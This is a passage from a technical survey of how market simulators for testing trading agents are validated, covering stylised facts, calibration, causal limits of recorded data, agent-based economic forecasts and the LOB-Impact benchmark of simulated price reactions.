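Shi and Cartlidge made the hidden value return to its average almost 6,000 times faster than it does by default in the software, so that the return would be more visible within a simulated hour. They also removed the value traders' preferences about how many shares to own, so that the traders would focus on profit. Both changes suited the experiment, but neither was based on measurements of real traders.

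Developers can use data to narrow some of these choices. Gould and colleagues describe a model by Preis and colleagues in which the number of traders affected the Hurst exponent of the simulated price changes, a measure of long memory. The model matched real data best with 150 to 500 traders posting limit orders and 150 to 500 sending market orders. This rules out a market of ten traders but leaves the ratio between the groups anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.3.

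### What anonymous orders leave open

Public order data are anonymous, so a developer cannot collect one trader's orders and work out the rule behind them. Noble and colleagues face the same obstacle in modelling races between fast traders. They say a detailed model would need an exchange's own data, which is not generally available.

Anonymity also makes market-wide patterns hard to interpret. Biais and colleagues found in 1995 that similar orders on the Paris exchange tended to follow one another. According to Gould and colleagues, the Biais team suggested that one trader might be splitting a large order, or that traders might be copying each other, reacting separately to the same news, or competing to offer the best price.

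Suppose that half of all orders in a recording are buy orders, but a buy order is followed by another buy order 60% of the time. In one market, this could happen because traders split their purchases into several orders and ignore everyone else. In another, nobody splits purchases, but some traders copy the last order. If the recording doesn't identify who placed each order, both markets could produce the same one.

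If the agent under test buys once and stops, nobody in the market of order-splitters responds, so the chance that the next order is a buy stays at 50%. In the market of copiers, it rises to 60%. A model that estimates this probability from the recording and treats the agent's order like any other will predict 60% in both cases. An agent-based model can represent either market, but the developer has to choose which.

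Other research can help with the choice. Gould and colleagues report that Bouchaud and colleagues attributed the pattern mainly to order-splitting and found no evidence of copying. If they are right, the fitted model in this example exaggerates how much other traders follow the agent, even though it estimates the 60% accurately from the data.

Recordings leave out other information besides traders' names. Many exchanges let traders hide part of an order, and some traders reveal nothing until they are ready to trade. The same share may also trade on several exchanges, so a recording from one covers only part of the market. Recorded data therefore only partly show how the market behaves.

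Even a complete recording with names would describe a market without the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar problem in medicine. Researchers can assign patients to treatments by a strict random procedure, but a doctor who applies the result to a new patient must still judge whether that patient is similar enough to those in the trial. A developer must likewise judge whether the recorded market is similar enough to the one the agent is about to join.

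### Fewer choices and a numerical score

Supporters of fitted models can accept all this and still argue that these models are more objective than agent-based ones, since objectivity comes in degrees. A fitted model usually leaves fewer numbers to the developer, and others can test many of the remaining choices. For example, someone who thinks 21 imbalance classes are too many can fit the model with 11 and compare the two on held-out data. The choice of period also matters little for Noble and colleagues' event probabilities, which were stable from one half-year to the next.

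Gould and colleagues make a similar case for models that describe orders as random processes, because researchers can estimate the parameters directly from data and make predictions that may turn out to be wrong. Farmer and colleagues did this in 2005 for 11 shares in London. They fitted a straight line to the real and predicted values, which would have a slope of 1 if the predictions were perfect. The slope was 0.99 for the average spread but 1.33 for a measure of how prices wander, where the model was weaker.

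Shi and Cartlidge also varied seven of their settings, including the minimum volume, across 800 simulated hours of trading to see how much each mattered. The distribution of market order sizes and the balance between market buy and sell orders had the most influence. The test left out the thousands of learned values inside the neural network, which Shi and Cartlidge describe as a black box. A critic can easily dispute a rule that compares the last 20 and 50 prices, but would struggle to find the equivalent assumption in the network.

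The reply works well if objectivity means openness to checking, fairly well if it means freedom from judgement, and less well if it means faithfulness to the facts. A score on held-out data compares models fairly only if they predict the same events, so modellers cannot use it to decide whether to merge trade messages, because merging changes the events. Nor can they use it to distinguish a market whose traders split their orders from one whose traders copy each other, because both markets produce the same data.

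The number of choices is also a poor guide to their importance. In the case studies by Noble and colleagues, the trading programs' profits depended heavily on the feedback rule, whose strength came from theory, so one such number can matter more to a developer than 94 carefully estimated probabilities.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Christian Hennig proposed in 2017 that their field stop using the labels "objective" and "subjective". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ian Hacking similarly recommends asking whether researchers have controlled specific sources of error. A developer using Shi and Cartlidge's simulator could run the agent with the minimum volume set to 10,000, 12,500 and 15,000 shares. If the agent's trading costs change substantially, the test result depends on the minimum volume, which somebody chose so that the simulated market would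 keep running.

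## What matching recorded statistics can show

Developers usually validate both agent-based and fitted simulators by checking how realistic they are without the agent under test. Most published comparisons with recorded data use stylised facts, which are statistical regularities that recur across many shares, markets and periods.

If a simulator's statistics don't match the recorded ones, its developer knows that something in the simulator is wrong. A match is harder to interpret because very different simulated markets can produce the same statistics.

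### The main stylised facts

The first version of *Get Real* (Vyetrenko et al., 2019) catalogues stylised facts from earlier research. The table lists some of them.

| Subject | What recordings of real markets show |
|---|---|
| Direction of price changes | Over periods longer than about 20 minutes, one change hardly predicts the next |
| Heavy tails | Extreme changes are far more common than under a bell curve, but less so over longer periods |
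| Volatility clustering | Volatile periods tend to follow volatile periods |
| Gains and losses | Share prices fall faster than they rise |
| Trading volume | Volume is higher in volatile periods and near the open and close |
| Order sizes | Sizes follow a power law, with an exponent of about 2 for limit orders and 2.3 to 2.7 for market orders |
| Market impact | The price moves further when buying and selling are more unequal |
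| Several assets | A share index moves closely with its largest members |

Jain and colleagues also include the average shape of the order book. The longest queues are near the mid-price for stocks with a narrow spread and some way from it for stocks with a wide spread.

Many of these facts concern returns. If *m* is the mid-price, the return over a period Δ is rₜ = ln mₜ₊Δ − ln mₜ, which is close to the percentage change when the change is small. The usual measure of heavy tails is excess kurtosis:

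excess kurtosis = (average of (rₜ − r̄)⁴) / σ⁴ − 3

Here r̄ is the average return and σ is the standard deviation. Subtracting 3 makes the result zero for a bell curve. Suppose the price moves by one unit in each of 98 minutes, half the time up and half down, and by five units in each of two other minutes, once up and once down. The average fourth power of the returns is 13.48 and their variance is 1.48, so the excess kurtosis is 13.48/1.48² − 3, or about 3.2. Without the two large moves, it would be −2.

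The formula for volatility clustering compares squared returns that are a time τ apart:

C(τ) = corr(rₜ², rₜ₊τ²)

Squaring each price change removes its direction and keeps its size. In share prices, C(τ), the correlation between squared changes separated by a time τ, stays positive for several days, which means that large changes tend to cluster together. Shuffling a recording's minute-by-minute changes into random order would leave the kurtosis exactly the same but remove the clustering, so a simulator can reproduce one of these properties and miss the other.

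Vyetrenko and colleagues compared two markets simulated in ABIDES with recorded data. One had 100 zero-intelligence traders. The other had 50 zero-intelligence traders, 24 momentum traders, one market maker and 25 traders who estimate from recent orders how likely somebody is to accept a given price. The recorded data were the returns of 50 randomly chosen US shares on each trading day of 2011 and the order flow in JPMorgan shares in June 2019.

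Both simulated markets had heavy-tailed returns and volatility clustering that faded over time. But neither reproduced the lack of correlation between successive returns or the relationship between volume and volatility seen in real markets. In the mixed market, trading was lightest near the open and close, the reverse of the real pattern. Vyetrenko and colleagues concluded that the mixed market was more realistic overall, but they judged this mostly by comparing curves on a chart.

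### Scoring the difference

*LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) replaced such judgements with numbers. It calculates a statistic, such as the spread, throughout the real and the simulated data, then measures how far apart the two distributions are. Its two measures of distance can give conflicting results. In this invented example, the spread is wrong in different ways in two simulators.

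| Spread | Real market | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 cents | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 cents | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 cents | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The L1 score is half the sum of the absolute differences between the columns. It is 0.10 for both simulators, because each puts 10% of its spreads in the wrong row. The Wasserstein distance also depends on how far off those spreads are. It is the smallest average amount by which the simulated spreads would have to change to match the real ones. This is 0.15 cents for A and 0.50 cents for B. (*LOB-Bench* rescales the data first so that scores for different statistics are comparable.) An agent tested in B would sometimes pay a ten-cent spread, which never occurs in the real market, and only the Wasserstein distance reflects how serious this error is.

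The software also scores some statistics under particular conditions, such as the spread at each hour of the day. A simulator whose average spread is right could still produce spreads that are too narrow at the opening, when real spreads are wide.

Nagy and colleagues scored five models on data for Alphabet and Intel shares. The best model was a larger version of the network Nagy's team introduced in 2023 to predict order messages. The constant-rate model of Cont and colleagues did well on the price levels at which orders arrive, but much worse on timing and volume. The world agent of Coletta and colleagues beat the constant-rate model on the Wasserstein distance but not on L1, and it failed on Intel shares, a type it was not designed for.

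All five models got worse the longer they ran. Nagy and colleagues also compared how real and simulated prices moved, on average, after six kinds of order event. The average gap between the two paths was 2.45 for the best model and 126 for one of the two networks trained on messages without the order book. Even a small gap on this test is weak evidence that a simulator would react correctly to a newcomer.

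The hardest test used another neural network, trained to tell real order books from generated ones. Given a real and a generated order book for Alphabet stock, it would pick the real one about 83% of the time if the other came from the best model, compared with 50% for guessing. It was almost always right when the other came from the constant-rate model. So even a model that matches most of the listed statistics can differ from the real market in ways those statistics don't measure.

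### What random traders can reproduce

Very simple assumptions about how traders behave can explain some stylised facts. Vyetrenko and colleagues cite work by Farmer and colleagues in which traders who placed orders at random reproduced market impact and the behaviour of prices and spreads. They also cite a study by Palit and colleagues in which simple traders produced heavy tails and long memory.

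The order book accounts for much of this. Most random orders join a queue or use up part of one, leaving the best prices unchanged. Occasionally an order uses up a short queue with empty prices behind it, and the price jumps. This produces many small price changes and a few large ones, a pattern that excess kurtosis measures. Price impact also follows from the matching rules, because a large purchase uses up the cheapest offers regardless of what other traders think.

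When random traders reproduce a fact, the experiment shows only that the market's rules can produce it. Vyetrenko and colleagues go too far in inferring that the fact must come from those rules instead of from strategic behaviour. Real heavy tails, for example, could also come from news or from traders copying each other. But because random traders can reproduce heavy tails, a developer who has added momentum traders and market makers cannot count them as evidence that the added traders are realistic.

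Random traders may also produce too weak an effect. In the comparison by Hashimoto and colleagues, random traders produced positive excess kurtosis, but far less than in the Tokyo data. A developer would have to compare the sizes to reject this simulator, because checking only that the figure is positive would let it pass. Palit and colleagues also suggested that volatility clustering may require strategic behaviour, which would make it a more informative test.

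### Twenty calibrations of one market

Even when a model's mechanism is fixed, recorded prices may not determine its parameters. Platt and Gebbie tested this in *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (2016), using the six-parameter model of Preis and colleagues, which Li and colleagues later used in their calibration tests. Two of the parameters control how far from the best price traders place limit orders, one controls how quickly the balance between market buying and selling drifts, and the other three set how often traders post, trade and cancel.

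Platt and Gebbie calibrated the model to a week of one-minute prices for Anglo American shares in Johannesburg. They scored each fit on a combination of the mean, standard deviation, kurtosis, a measure of long memory and the overall distribution. They ran the calibration 20 times from random starting values, and the runs reached similar scores with different parameters. For example, the rate of limit orders per trader per step averaged about 0.20 across the runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.10.

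Platt and Gebbie then plotted the score against pairs of parameters. The score changed little across most values of the three frequencies and the drift, so a wide range of values fitted about equally well. The two parameters for order prices had a clear effect on the score. When Platt and Gebbie fixed the other four parameters and searched eight more times, the 95% intervals for these two were narrow, at 193 to 197 and 18.7 to 19.4. When they searched for the other four alone, they still could not determine their values.

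Platt and Gebbie think the cause is realistic order matching, which makes the price depend on individual orders and their flow, and only loosely on how the traders behave. The calibration may also have contributed, because it gave little weight to kurtosis. The simulated kurtosis in the best run was about 2.4 to 3.4, compared with 1.2 in the recording. The researchers also used only prices. A developer with the full order data could set some of the frequencies by counting how often orders arrive and disappear.

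Platt and Gebbie had found the same problem in their earlier study of a model by Jacob Leal and colleagues, who had varied the number of high-frequency traders to see how it affected flash crashes. The model reproduced several stylised facts, but Platt and Gebbie could not determine the number of high-frequency traders from prices. A developer who used the model to predict how often crashes occur would be relying on a number that had not been established from the data.

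Two simulated markets with similar prices can respond differently to an ordinary trade. Suppose one market receives ten new orders and eight cancellations per second, and the other receives 100 new orders and 98 cancellations. Their one-minute prices might look alike, but after the agent under test buys 40 shares, new sellers could arrive ten times as fast in the second market, making the agent's next purchase cheaper there than in the first.

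### Patterns that developers did not use

Counting messages would distinguish those two markets. Pattern-oriented modelling, an approach from ecology, uses the same reasoning and requires a model to match several patterns at different levels at once. For a market, these could be the flow of individual orders, the shape of the order book and the daily price changes. Each additional pattern can rule out explanations that fit the others.

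A match is stronger evidence if the developers did not build the pattern into the model. Vyetrenko and colleagues did build in the daily trading pattern in the later version of *Get Real*. Platt and Gebbie instead calibrated their model to prices, then checked whether the direction of trades had long memory, as it did in the recording. It did with the calibrated parameters but not with the original ones. Because they had not fitted the model to the direction of trades, this match counts in the model's favour. However, many values of the drift parameter produced the same long memory, so the match did not determine that parameter.

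A model can also be checked against data from after its training period. Nagy and colleagues trained their network on data from 2022 and tested it on data from January 2023. But that month was an ordinary sample of the same market, and a model could pass this test while being wrong about conditions that occurred in neither period.

### Forecasts of a national economy

To forecast, a model must produce a specific number that can turn out to be wrong. The best evidence on forecasts from agent-based models comes from economics. According to *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), a survey of the field, Bergmann built an agent-based model for the United States in 1974 and matched national statistics for 1967 to 1970. Later researchers mostly used such models to reproduce stylised facts. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), which introduces software for agent-based modelling in economics, describes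 competitive forecasting as an important step forward.

Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) took that step in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* to answer the criticism that agent-based models have so many parameters that they can match any data. Their model represents all of Austria's firms and its roughly 8.8 million people, and takes most parameters directly from official statistics. The simulated people and firms follow rules of thumb and predict growth and inflation from recent values.

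They started the model from 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, ran it up to 12 quarters ahead and averaged 500 runs each time. They compared its errors with those of several standard models. An AR model predicts each variable from its own last value, while a VAR model uses the last values of all the variables. An error-correction model adds long-run relationships between the variables. A DSGE model, the type central banks commonly use, derives its forecasts from economic theory. The table shows how much better or worse the GDP forecasts were, measured by root mean squared error.

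| Quarters ahead | Agent-based compared with VAR | Error-correction compared with VAR | Agent-based compared with AR | DSGE compared with AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% worse | 11.9% better | 1.7% better | 1.1% better |
| 4 | 25.6% better | 56.6% better | 5.5% worse | 8.2% worse |
| 12 | 49.2% better | 64.6% better | 2.7% worse | 3.7% better |

None of the agent-based model's differences in this table was statistically significant. Its large gains over the VAR model are mostly due to the VAR model's poor forecasts, which had twice the AR model's error at 12 quarters. Forecasts for individual industries were mixed. The agent-based model was more accurate than the VAR model for construction, but its error for real estate was almost four times the VAR model's at 12 quarters.

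Forecasting as accurately as a good statistical model is an achievement for a simulation with millions of participants, and it shows that such simulations can do more than describe the past. But the AR model contains no people or firms, so equal accuracy is little evidence that the simulated ones behave realistically. The simulated people and firms also use an AR rule to form expectations, which may help explain why the results are so close.

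Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Poledna and colleagues used revised data, and Austria's tables of trade between industries, which supply many of the parameters, appear four to five years late. They were mainly interested in how well the model fits the Austrian economy, and left testing it on the data available at the time for later.

Several teams have since built on this work. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) covers 38 countries and reports smaller errors than the original model's, although in its Austrian example every model predicted investment badly. Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025), in *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*, found that forecasts from a model of Italy were about as good as those from basic statistical models. Hommes and Poledna (2026), in *Forecasting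 economic crises*, report that their model of the euro area beat its benchmarks and predicted the start of the 2008 recession without any outside shock. They built it knowing that the recession had happened, so the result is weaker evidence than a forecast published in 2007 would have been.

Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, asked how simple such a model could be. The model has about 2,000 workers, who form about 340 firms, and its main input is one table of trade between industries. Firms start up where demand is unmet and close when their money runs out. Its average error for Austria's annual growth was 1.22 percentage points over nine years. In the five years without a crisis, the error was 0.42 points, compared with 0.48 for WIFO, an Austrian forecasting institute.

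Jaraiz concludes that much of the accuracy comes from the table. If so, underdetermination affects forecasts too, because two very different simulated populations can predict Austrian growth about equally well. The same model overestimated growth by an average of 3.7 points in Germany and 2.76 in France, a fault that a comparison with stylised facts might not have revealed. Jaraiz links these errors to German exports and to the way household wealth feeds back into spending.

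Chance makes forecasts hard to judge, because even a good model may miss the one outcome that happens. In *Has the Deep Neural Network Learned the Stochastic Process?*, Kumar, Kang and colleagues (2024) simulated forest fires 1,000 times from the same starting point and got many different outcomes. They recommend also checking whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 places a 30% chance of burning and 24 burn, the error for that group is 0.06. A low error is necessary but not sufficient, since a model that gave every place the average chance of burning would score well even though it couldn't predict where the fire would spread.

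### Validation for a stated use

In 1994, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued in *Science* that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, in the sense of establishing that it is true. They were writing about the earth sciences, but the argument also applies to markets:

1. A true model would make correct predictions, but correct predictions do not prove that a model is true. A different model might make the same ones, or two errors in the same model might cancel out.
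2. To rule out these possibilities, researchers would need a closed system in which they knew every input.
3. Natural systems are open, and some inputs are always unknown or only estimated.
4. Agreement with data can therefore support a model to some degree but never verify it.

A market is open in this sense, because news, hidden orders and trading on other exchanges all affect it.

Robert Sargent, who wrote widely used guides to validating simulations, set a more modest standard, under which a model must be accurate enough for its intended purpose in the conditions where people will use it. Developers can check this even though nobody can prove a model true. For example, a broker might need to predict trading costs to within half a cent per share, for orders of up to 1% of daily volume on ordinary days. A simulator that meets that standard could still be useless for studying crashes.

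The purpose also determines which data matter. To check the broker's requirement, developers need the costs of real orders of that size, which stylised facts don't include. Heavy tails and volatility clustering are more relevant to an agent that has to limit its losses when prices move suddenly.

A simulator that matches the relevant statistics on new data is good enough to find many faults in an agent's software, such as a program that freezes during a burst of orders or misreads a wide spread. It can also reasonably estimate the results of an agent that trades too little for others to notice, provided the market stays similar. If the agent trades enough to move the price, or regularly enough for others to anticipate it, its results depend on how other traders react, which the developers have not yet tested.

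## Whether the simulated world reacts correctly to the agent under test

In *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023) introduced the distinction between realism in isolation and interactive realism. They pointed out that developers of data-trained market simulators had mostly checked only the simulators' undisturbed output, and argued for also testing how the simulators react to an outside trader.

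Replay matches every recorded statistic when no agent is present, because its output is the recording itself, but it can still react wrongly to an agent. Coletta and colleagues tested its reactions with a program that bought steadily for five minutes and accounted for about 70% of the volume traded. The price rose further in replay than in their data-trained simulator, because no new sellers arrived to replace the shares the program had bought. When the buying stopped, the price quickly returned to its historical path. Replay barely reacted to a trader who kept a large buy order waiting at the best price, although such orders move prices in real markets.

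*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) treats ordinary observation as an "empty" intervention, in which nobody changes anything. A simulator that reacted correctly to every possible agent, including one that never trades, would therefore also produce realistic output when undisturbed. But realistic undisturbed output does not guarantee correct reactions, even with unlimited data.

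### Two worlds with the same recording

Suppose one order arrives in a market each minute, and the price then moves up or down by one tick, the smallest permitted step.

In world A, orders move the price. Buy and sell orders are equally common and arrive at random. After a buy order, the price rises 80% of the time and falls 20%. After a sell order, it falls 80% of the time.

In world B, orders have no effect on the price. Each minute brings hidden news, equally likely to be good or bad, and the price rises on good news and falls on bad. Traders get an early hint that is right 80% of the time, and they buy if the hint is good and sell if it is bad.

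Both worlds produce the same recording:

| | Price rises | Price falls |
|---|---|---|
| Buy order | 40% of minutes | 10% of minutes |
| Sell order | 10% of minutes | 40% of minutes |

Recording for longer or testing on held-back data would not show which world the data came from, just as neither could distinguish the order-splitters from the copiers in the earlier example.

The two worlds differ when the agent under test buys for reasons unrelated to the news. In world A, the expected price change is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1), or 0.6 of a tick. In world B, the news is still as likely to be bad as good, so the expected change is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1), or zero. A simulator that has learned from the recording that prices rise after buy orders, and treats the agent's order like any other, will predict 0.6 in both worlds. A developer who relied on it in world B would think buying carries an extra cost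 when it doesn't.

Causal notation distinguishes observing a purchase from causing one. The probability of a rise given an observed purchase, P(rise | buy), is 0.8 in both worlds. The probability of a rise when an outsider causes the purchase, P(rise | do(buy)), is 0.8 in world A and 0.5 in world B.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished three levels of causal question, about seeing, doing and imagining what would have happened otherwise. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that data from one level almost always leave questions at the higher levels open. The exceptions have measure zero among all possible systems of causes. Researchers can still learn about reactions from recordings, but only by adding assumptions about what causes what. In the example, it would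 be enough to know that traders receive no hints about the news.

### Evidence about which world is real

Finance researchers have debated the same question for years. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) gives three reasons why prices might rise when people buy. The buyer may have correctly predicted a rise that was coming anyway, which is the only one of the three reasons present in World B. Alternatively, other traders may take the purchase as a sign of good news, or random changes in supply and demand may move the price without any information.

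Anonymity may justify assuming that people will react to the agent's order as they would to any other. *Price Impact* (2009) argues that because other traders can't tell an informed order from an uninformed one, they must on average react to both in the same way, provided that the orders look alike. But the price change after a recorded order also reflects any news its sender had anticipated, so an agent without that knowledge shouldn't expect the same change.

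*The short-term price impact of trades is universal* (2017) compared trades by one investment firm, Capital Fund Management, with those of the rest of the market, and found similar short-term effects. Other traders copied the firm's trades for a very short time, then new waiting orders or trades in the opposite direction pushed the price back. Real traders thus seem to follow a trade first and then trade against it, which may help explain why the simulators of Shi and Cartlidge and of Noble and colleagues differ in whether other traders follow the agent or trade against it. The firm chose when to trade, though, so its records are not the same as forced orders.

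### Randomised live orders

A firm can tell the two worlds apart by trading at random times. Suppose a program tosses a coin every minute and buys only on heads. The tosses are independent of the news, so any average difference in price between heads and tails must come from the purchases. The difference would be 0.6 of a tick in world A and zero in world B.

The number of trades this takes depends on how large the effect is compared with ordinary price movements. Nigmatulin and colleagues use a standard formula to plan their simulated experiments, and it gives a rough idea for live ones:

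n = 9σ² / P²

Here P is the effect to detect, σ is the standard deviation of the price change, and n is the number of trials needed for the effect to be three standard errors from zero. If σ is one tick, the firm needs 25 purchases to detect an effect of 0.6 ticks and 22,500 to detect an effect of 0.02 ticks.

Each of these trades costs real money, so methods that need fewer are valuable. *Getting More for Less* (Webster and Westray, 2025) presents one for firms whose own price forecasts influence when they trade, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a trade from the forecast behind it. The paper reports that this method draws more reliable conclusions from small live experiments than traditional statistical methods. A broker that has to carry out clients' orders anyway could also randomise how quickly it trades and compare the results. But most academic researchers can't run live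 experiments.

### Programs that exploited a data-trained simulator

Without live experiments, developers can still look for reactions that are clearly wrong. If a very simple strategy makes steady profits in a simulator, the simulator is probably flawed, because real competitors would soon take those profits away. Coletta's team applied this test to the neural-network world agent it had introduced in 2022.

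The simulator had seemed to react well to the five-minute purchase described above. The price rose quickly, then more slowly, and afterwards fell back to about two-thirds of its peak, the same shape that studies of real markets have found. However, a large waiting buy order moved the simulated price more than the market orders did, which Coletta and colleagues had not expected.

They traced much of this to one input, the imbalance between buy and sell orders at the best prices. They fixed this input at an unusually high or low value, ran 60 simulations of 20 minutes each, and compared them with the same simulations run without this change. A high value made the simulated price drift upwards. Imbalance also predicts price changes in real markets, but the generator relied on it too heavily.

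Coletta and colleagues then wrote three strategies, each of which started and ended without any shares:

- **A simple market maker.** It kept equal buy and sell orders at a fixed distance from the best prices and updated them every five seconds. It made consistent profits at a range of distances, although it did nothing to limit how many shares it might end up holding.
- **Lopsided orders.** This program kept a buy order for 200 shares just behind the best bid and a much smaller sell order on the other side. The imbalance pushed up the simulated price while the program accumulated shares, which it then sold at a profit.
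- **Undercutting.** The generator set the price of each new sell order relative to the best ask. The program placed one small sell order below the existing best ask, so the generator placed its own sell orders lower too. The program also sold larger quantities at slightly higher prices and bought the shares back after the price had fallen.

Pushing the price up with market orders did not work, because selling the shares again cost more than the program had gained.

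Coletta and colleagues also trained a program by reinforcement learning. It could see only its own holdings and the spread, and chose from 15 ways of placing orders. It learned a combination of the simple market-making and lopsided strategies without being shown either. It had mainly learned to exploit the simulator's faults, but a developer who saw only its rising profits might conclude that it had learned to trade.

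They tried three repairs:

| Version | Change | Lopsided orders | Simple market maker | Realism in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Profit | Steady profit | Close to recorded data |
| 1 | More inputs, such as imbalance over ten price levels | About break-even | Loss | Similar, with slightly better prices |
| 2 | As version 1, but without imbalance at the best prices | No longer controls the price | Small loss | Prices move more than 20% from the open |
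| 3 | Imbalance measured over a random number of levels, from one to five | Large loss | Large loss | Prices move about 10% from the open |

Version 1 made the simulator harder to exploit and its prices more realistic. Versions 2 and 3 were harder to exploit but produced less realistic prices, because imbalance does help predict price movements. None of the three fixes the weakness that undercutting exploits, because all still set prices relative to the best bid and ask.

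Coletta and colleagues prefer a simulator that is too hard to one that is too easy, because strategies rarely do better in live trading than in tests. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid losses. But losses in the simulator are not evidence that it reacts correctly, because the strategies would also lose money in a simulator that always moved the price against the agent. Coletta and colleagues suggest that trading firms run programs with known live results in the simulator and compare the simulated profits with the live ones, which is a better check.

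### The square-root law

Developers can also compare the simulated reaction with what usually happens to prices when somebody makes a large trade. The best-documented regularity is the square-root law. For a metaorder, it has this form:

price change = c × σ × √(Q/V)

Here Q is the number of shares in the metaorder, V is the number traded in the market that day, σ is the share's daily volatility, and c is a constant.

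*Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) estimated c at 0.842 on average. If a share costs $30 and has a daily volatility of 2%, buying 1% of the day's volume would raise the price by 0.842 × 2% × √0.01 = 0.168%, or about 5 cents. Buying 4% would raise it by about 10 cents, compared with about 20 cents if impact were proportional to size.

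Sato and Kanazawa found evidence for the law that is unusually strong for a regularity in finance. They had data on every trading account on the Tokyo exchange from 2012 to 2019, whereas most studies of the law use one firm's private records. They could therefore link the small orders that came from one trader. They fitted the exponent, which is 0.5 if the law holds exactly, separately for 2,299 datasets on individual shares and got an average of 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. Artificial data with an exponent of exactly 0.5 gave the same average and almost the same spread, so the small differences between shares could be due to chance.

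One explanation involves traders who would sell at a higher price but have not yet placed an order. Suppose few of them would sell near the current price and more would sell further above it, so that the number of shares they would sell at a distance *x* above the current price is *kx*. The total up to that distance is *kx*²/2. To buy Q shares, a trader must push the price up until *kx*²/2 = Q, which gives *x* = √(2Q/*k*). *Agent-based models for latent liquidity and concave price impact* (2013) builds simulated markets around this kind of hidden supply and demand. It also notes that the law seems odd at first, because the effects of two purchases do not simply add up. In the example above, the first 1% of daily volume moves the price by 5 cents and the next 1% by only 2 cents more.

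*The "double" square-root law* (2025) studied the individual orders within metaorders, also on the Tokyo exchange. Each order's effect faded with the inverse square root of time. If orders arrive at regular intervals and each has an initial effect of one unit, the total effect after 100 orders is 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√100, or about 18.6 units. After 400 orders it is about 38.6, so four times as many orders have roughly twice the effect. The law also held for artificial metaorders made by scrambling the traders' identities, which counts against the idea that a large buyer's private information causes the pattern. However, real traders had still chosen when to send each order, so the result is not the same as forcing an order in world A or B.

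Nigmatulin and colleagues also cite studies of how a metaorder's impact decays after the order ends. The impact fell to about two-thirds of its peak after one or two times the order's duration, and to about half after ten times that duration. A realistic simulator should therefore show both an exponent near 0.5 and a partial reversal.

A simulator may have the right exponent for price impact even if nobody has tested how it reacts to new orders. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II* (2025) found the square-root impact law in a simulated market by grouping existing simulated orders into artificial metaorders. This shows that the simulated recording has a realistic pattern, but testing the market's reactions would require inserting new orders.

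### The LOB-Impact benchmark

In October 2026, Nigmatulin and colleagues published the most thorough test of interactive realism so far. They inserted metaorders into 13 models of the order book, using January 2026 data on five US shares (AMD, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Electronic Arts).

Four of the models are versions of replay, one plain and three with a simple rule for moving prices after the agent trades. Four are classical models fitted to recorded data: a constant-rate model, a variant of it that reacts to recent price changes, a Hawkes process and a queue-reactive model. The other five are neural networks that predict the next market message. Their training data runs up to December 2025, so it excludes the test month.

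The main experiment worked like this:

1. The model received a stretch of real messages to start from.
2. The program inserted a market order of typical size for that share, for example 20 shares of AMD.
3. The model generated messages until it was time for the next inserted order. The gaps were long enough for the inserted orders to make up 10% of all market orders. For AMD, this meant about 400 messages between orders.
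4. The program repeated this until it had inserted 100 orders, which took about 40,000 messages for AMD.

Nigmatulin and colleagues ran 1,024 simulations of buying and 1,024 of selling for each share, spread over 20 trading days. They calculated impact as half the difference between the price changes in the two cases, which removes drift unrelated to the orders. If the price rises by 10 ticks when the program buys and falls by 6 when it sells, the impact is 8 ticks and the drift is 2.

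They then ran each neural network again with the inserted orders hidden from it, much as Shi and Cartlidge did with their background trader. This blind control measures the mechanical part of the impact. They needed it because the versions of replay with a price rule had exponents similar to those of some of the neural networks, so an exponent can't show whether a model is reacting.

The table gives the results for AMD. The amplitude corresponds to the constant c. Nigmatulin and colleagues take 0.5 as its usual value in real markets, but they measure volatility differently from Sato and Kanazawa. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the program inserted ten orders and then waited ten times as long as the buying or selling had taken.

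| Model | Exponent | Amplitude | Impact after the wait, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real markets | 0.5 | 0.5 | About one-half |
| Plain replay | None found | About 0 | – |
| Replay with a price effect that fades | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Constant-rate model | None found | None found | – |
| Hawkes process | None found | 0.03 | – |
| Queue-reactive model | 0.72 | 0.09 | 1.12 |
| Neural network S5-120M | 0.66 | 2.24 | 1.19 |
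| Neural network S5-4k | 0.79 | 4.00 | 1.15 |
| Neural network Mamba3 | 0.87 | 7.65 | 1.16 |
| Neural network Mamba3-4k | 0.93 | 8.38 | 1.36 |
| Neural network GDN | 0.90 | 8.57 | 0.88 |

All five neural networks reacted to the inserted orders on all five shares without being trained to. In all 25 cases the impact was at least three times as large as in the blind control, and in 16 it was more than ten times as large. The objection that a model fitted to data cannot react is therefore wrong for these networks.

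But the reactions were not realistic. The exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, and the 95% interval excluded 0.5 in every case. On AMD, an order four times as large would move the price about 2.5 to 3.6 times as far, depending on the network, instead of twice as far. The amplitudes on AMD were about four to seventeen times the real value. Those on Electronic Arts, the only one of the five shares missing from the training data, were even higher, ranging from 12 to 50.

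No neural network showed a credible fall in price after the orders stopped. In four of the five, the price of AMD kept moving in the same direction. In GDN the price fell back, but it also drifted by 127 ticks when nobody inserted any orders, so the fall may not have been a recovery. An agent trained in such a simulator might learn that it can push up the price and sell later at a profit. It might also trade too slowly because the simulator exaggerates the cost of large orders.

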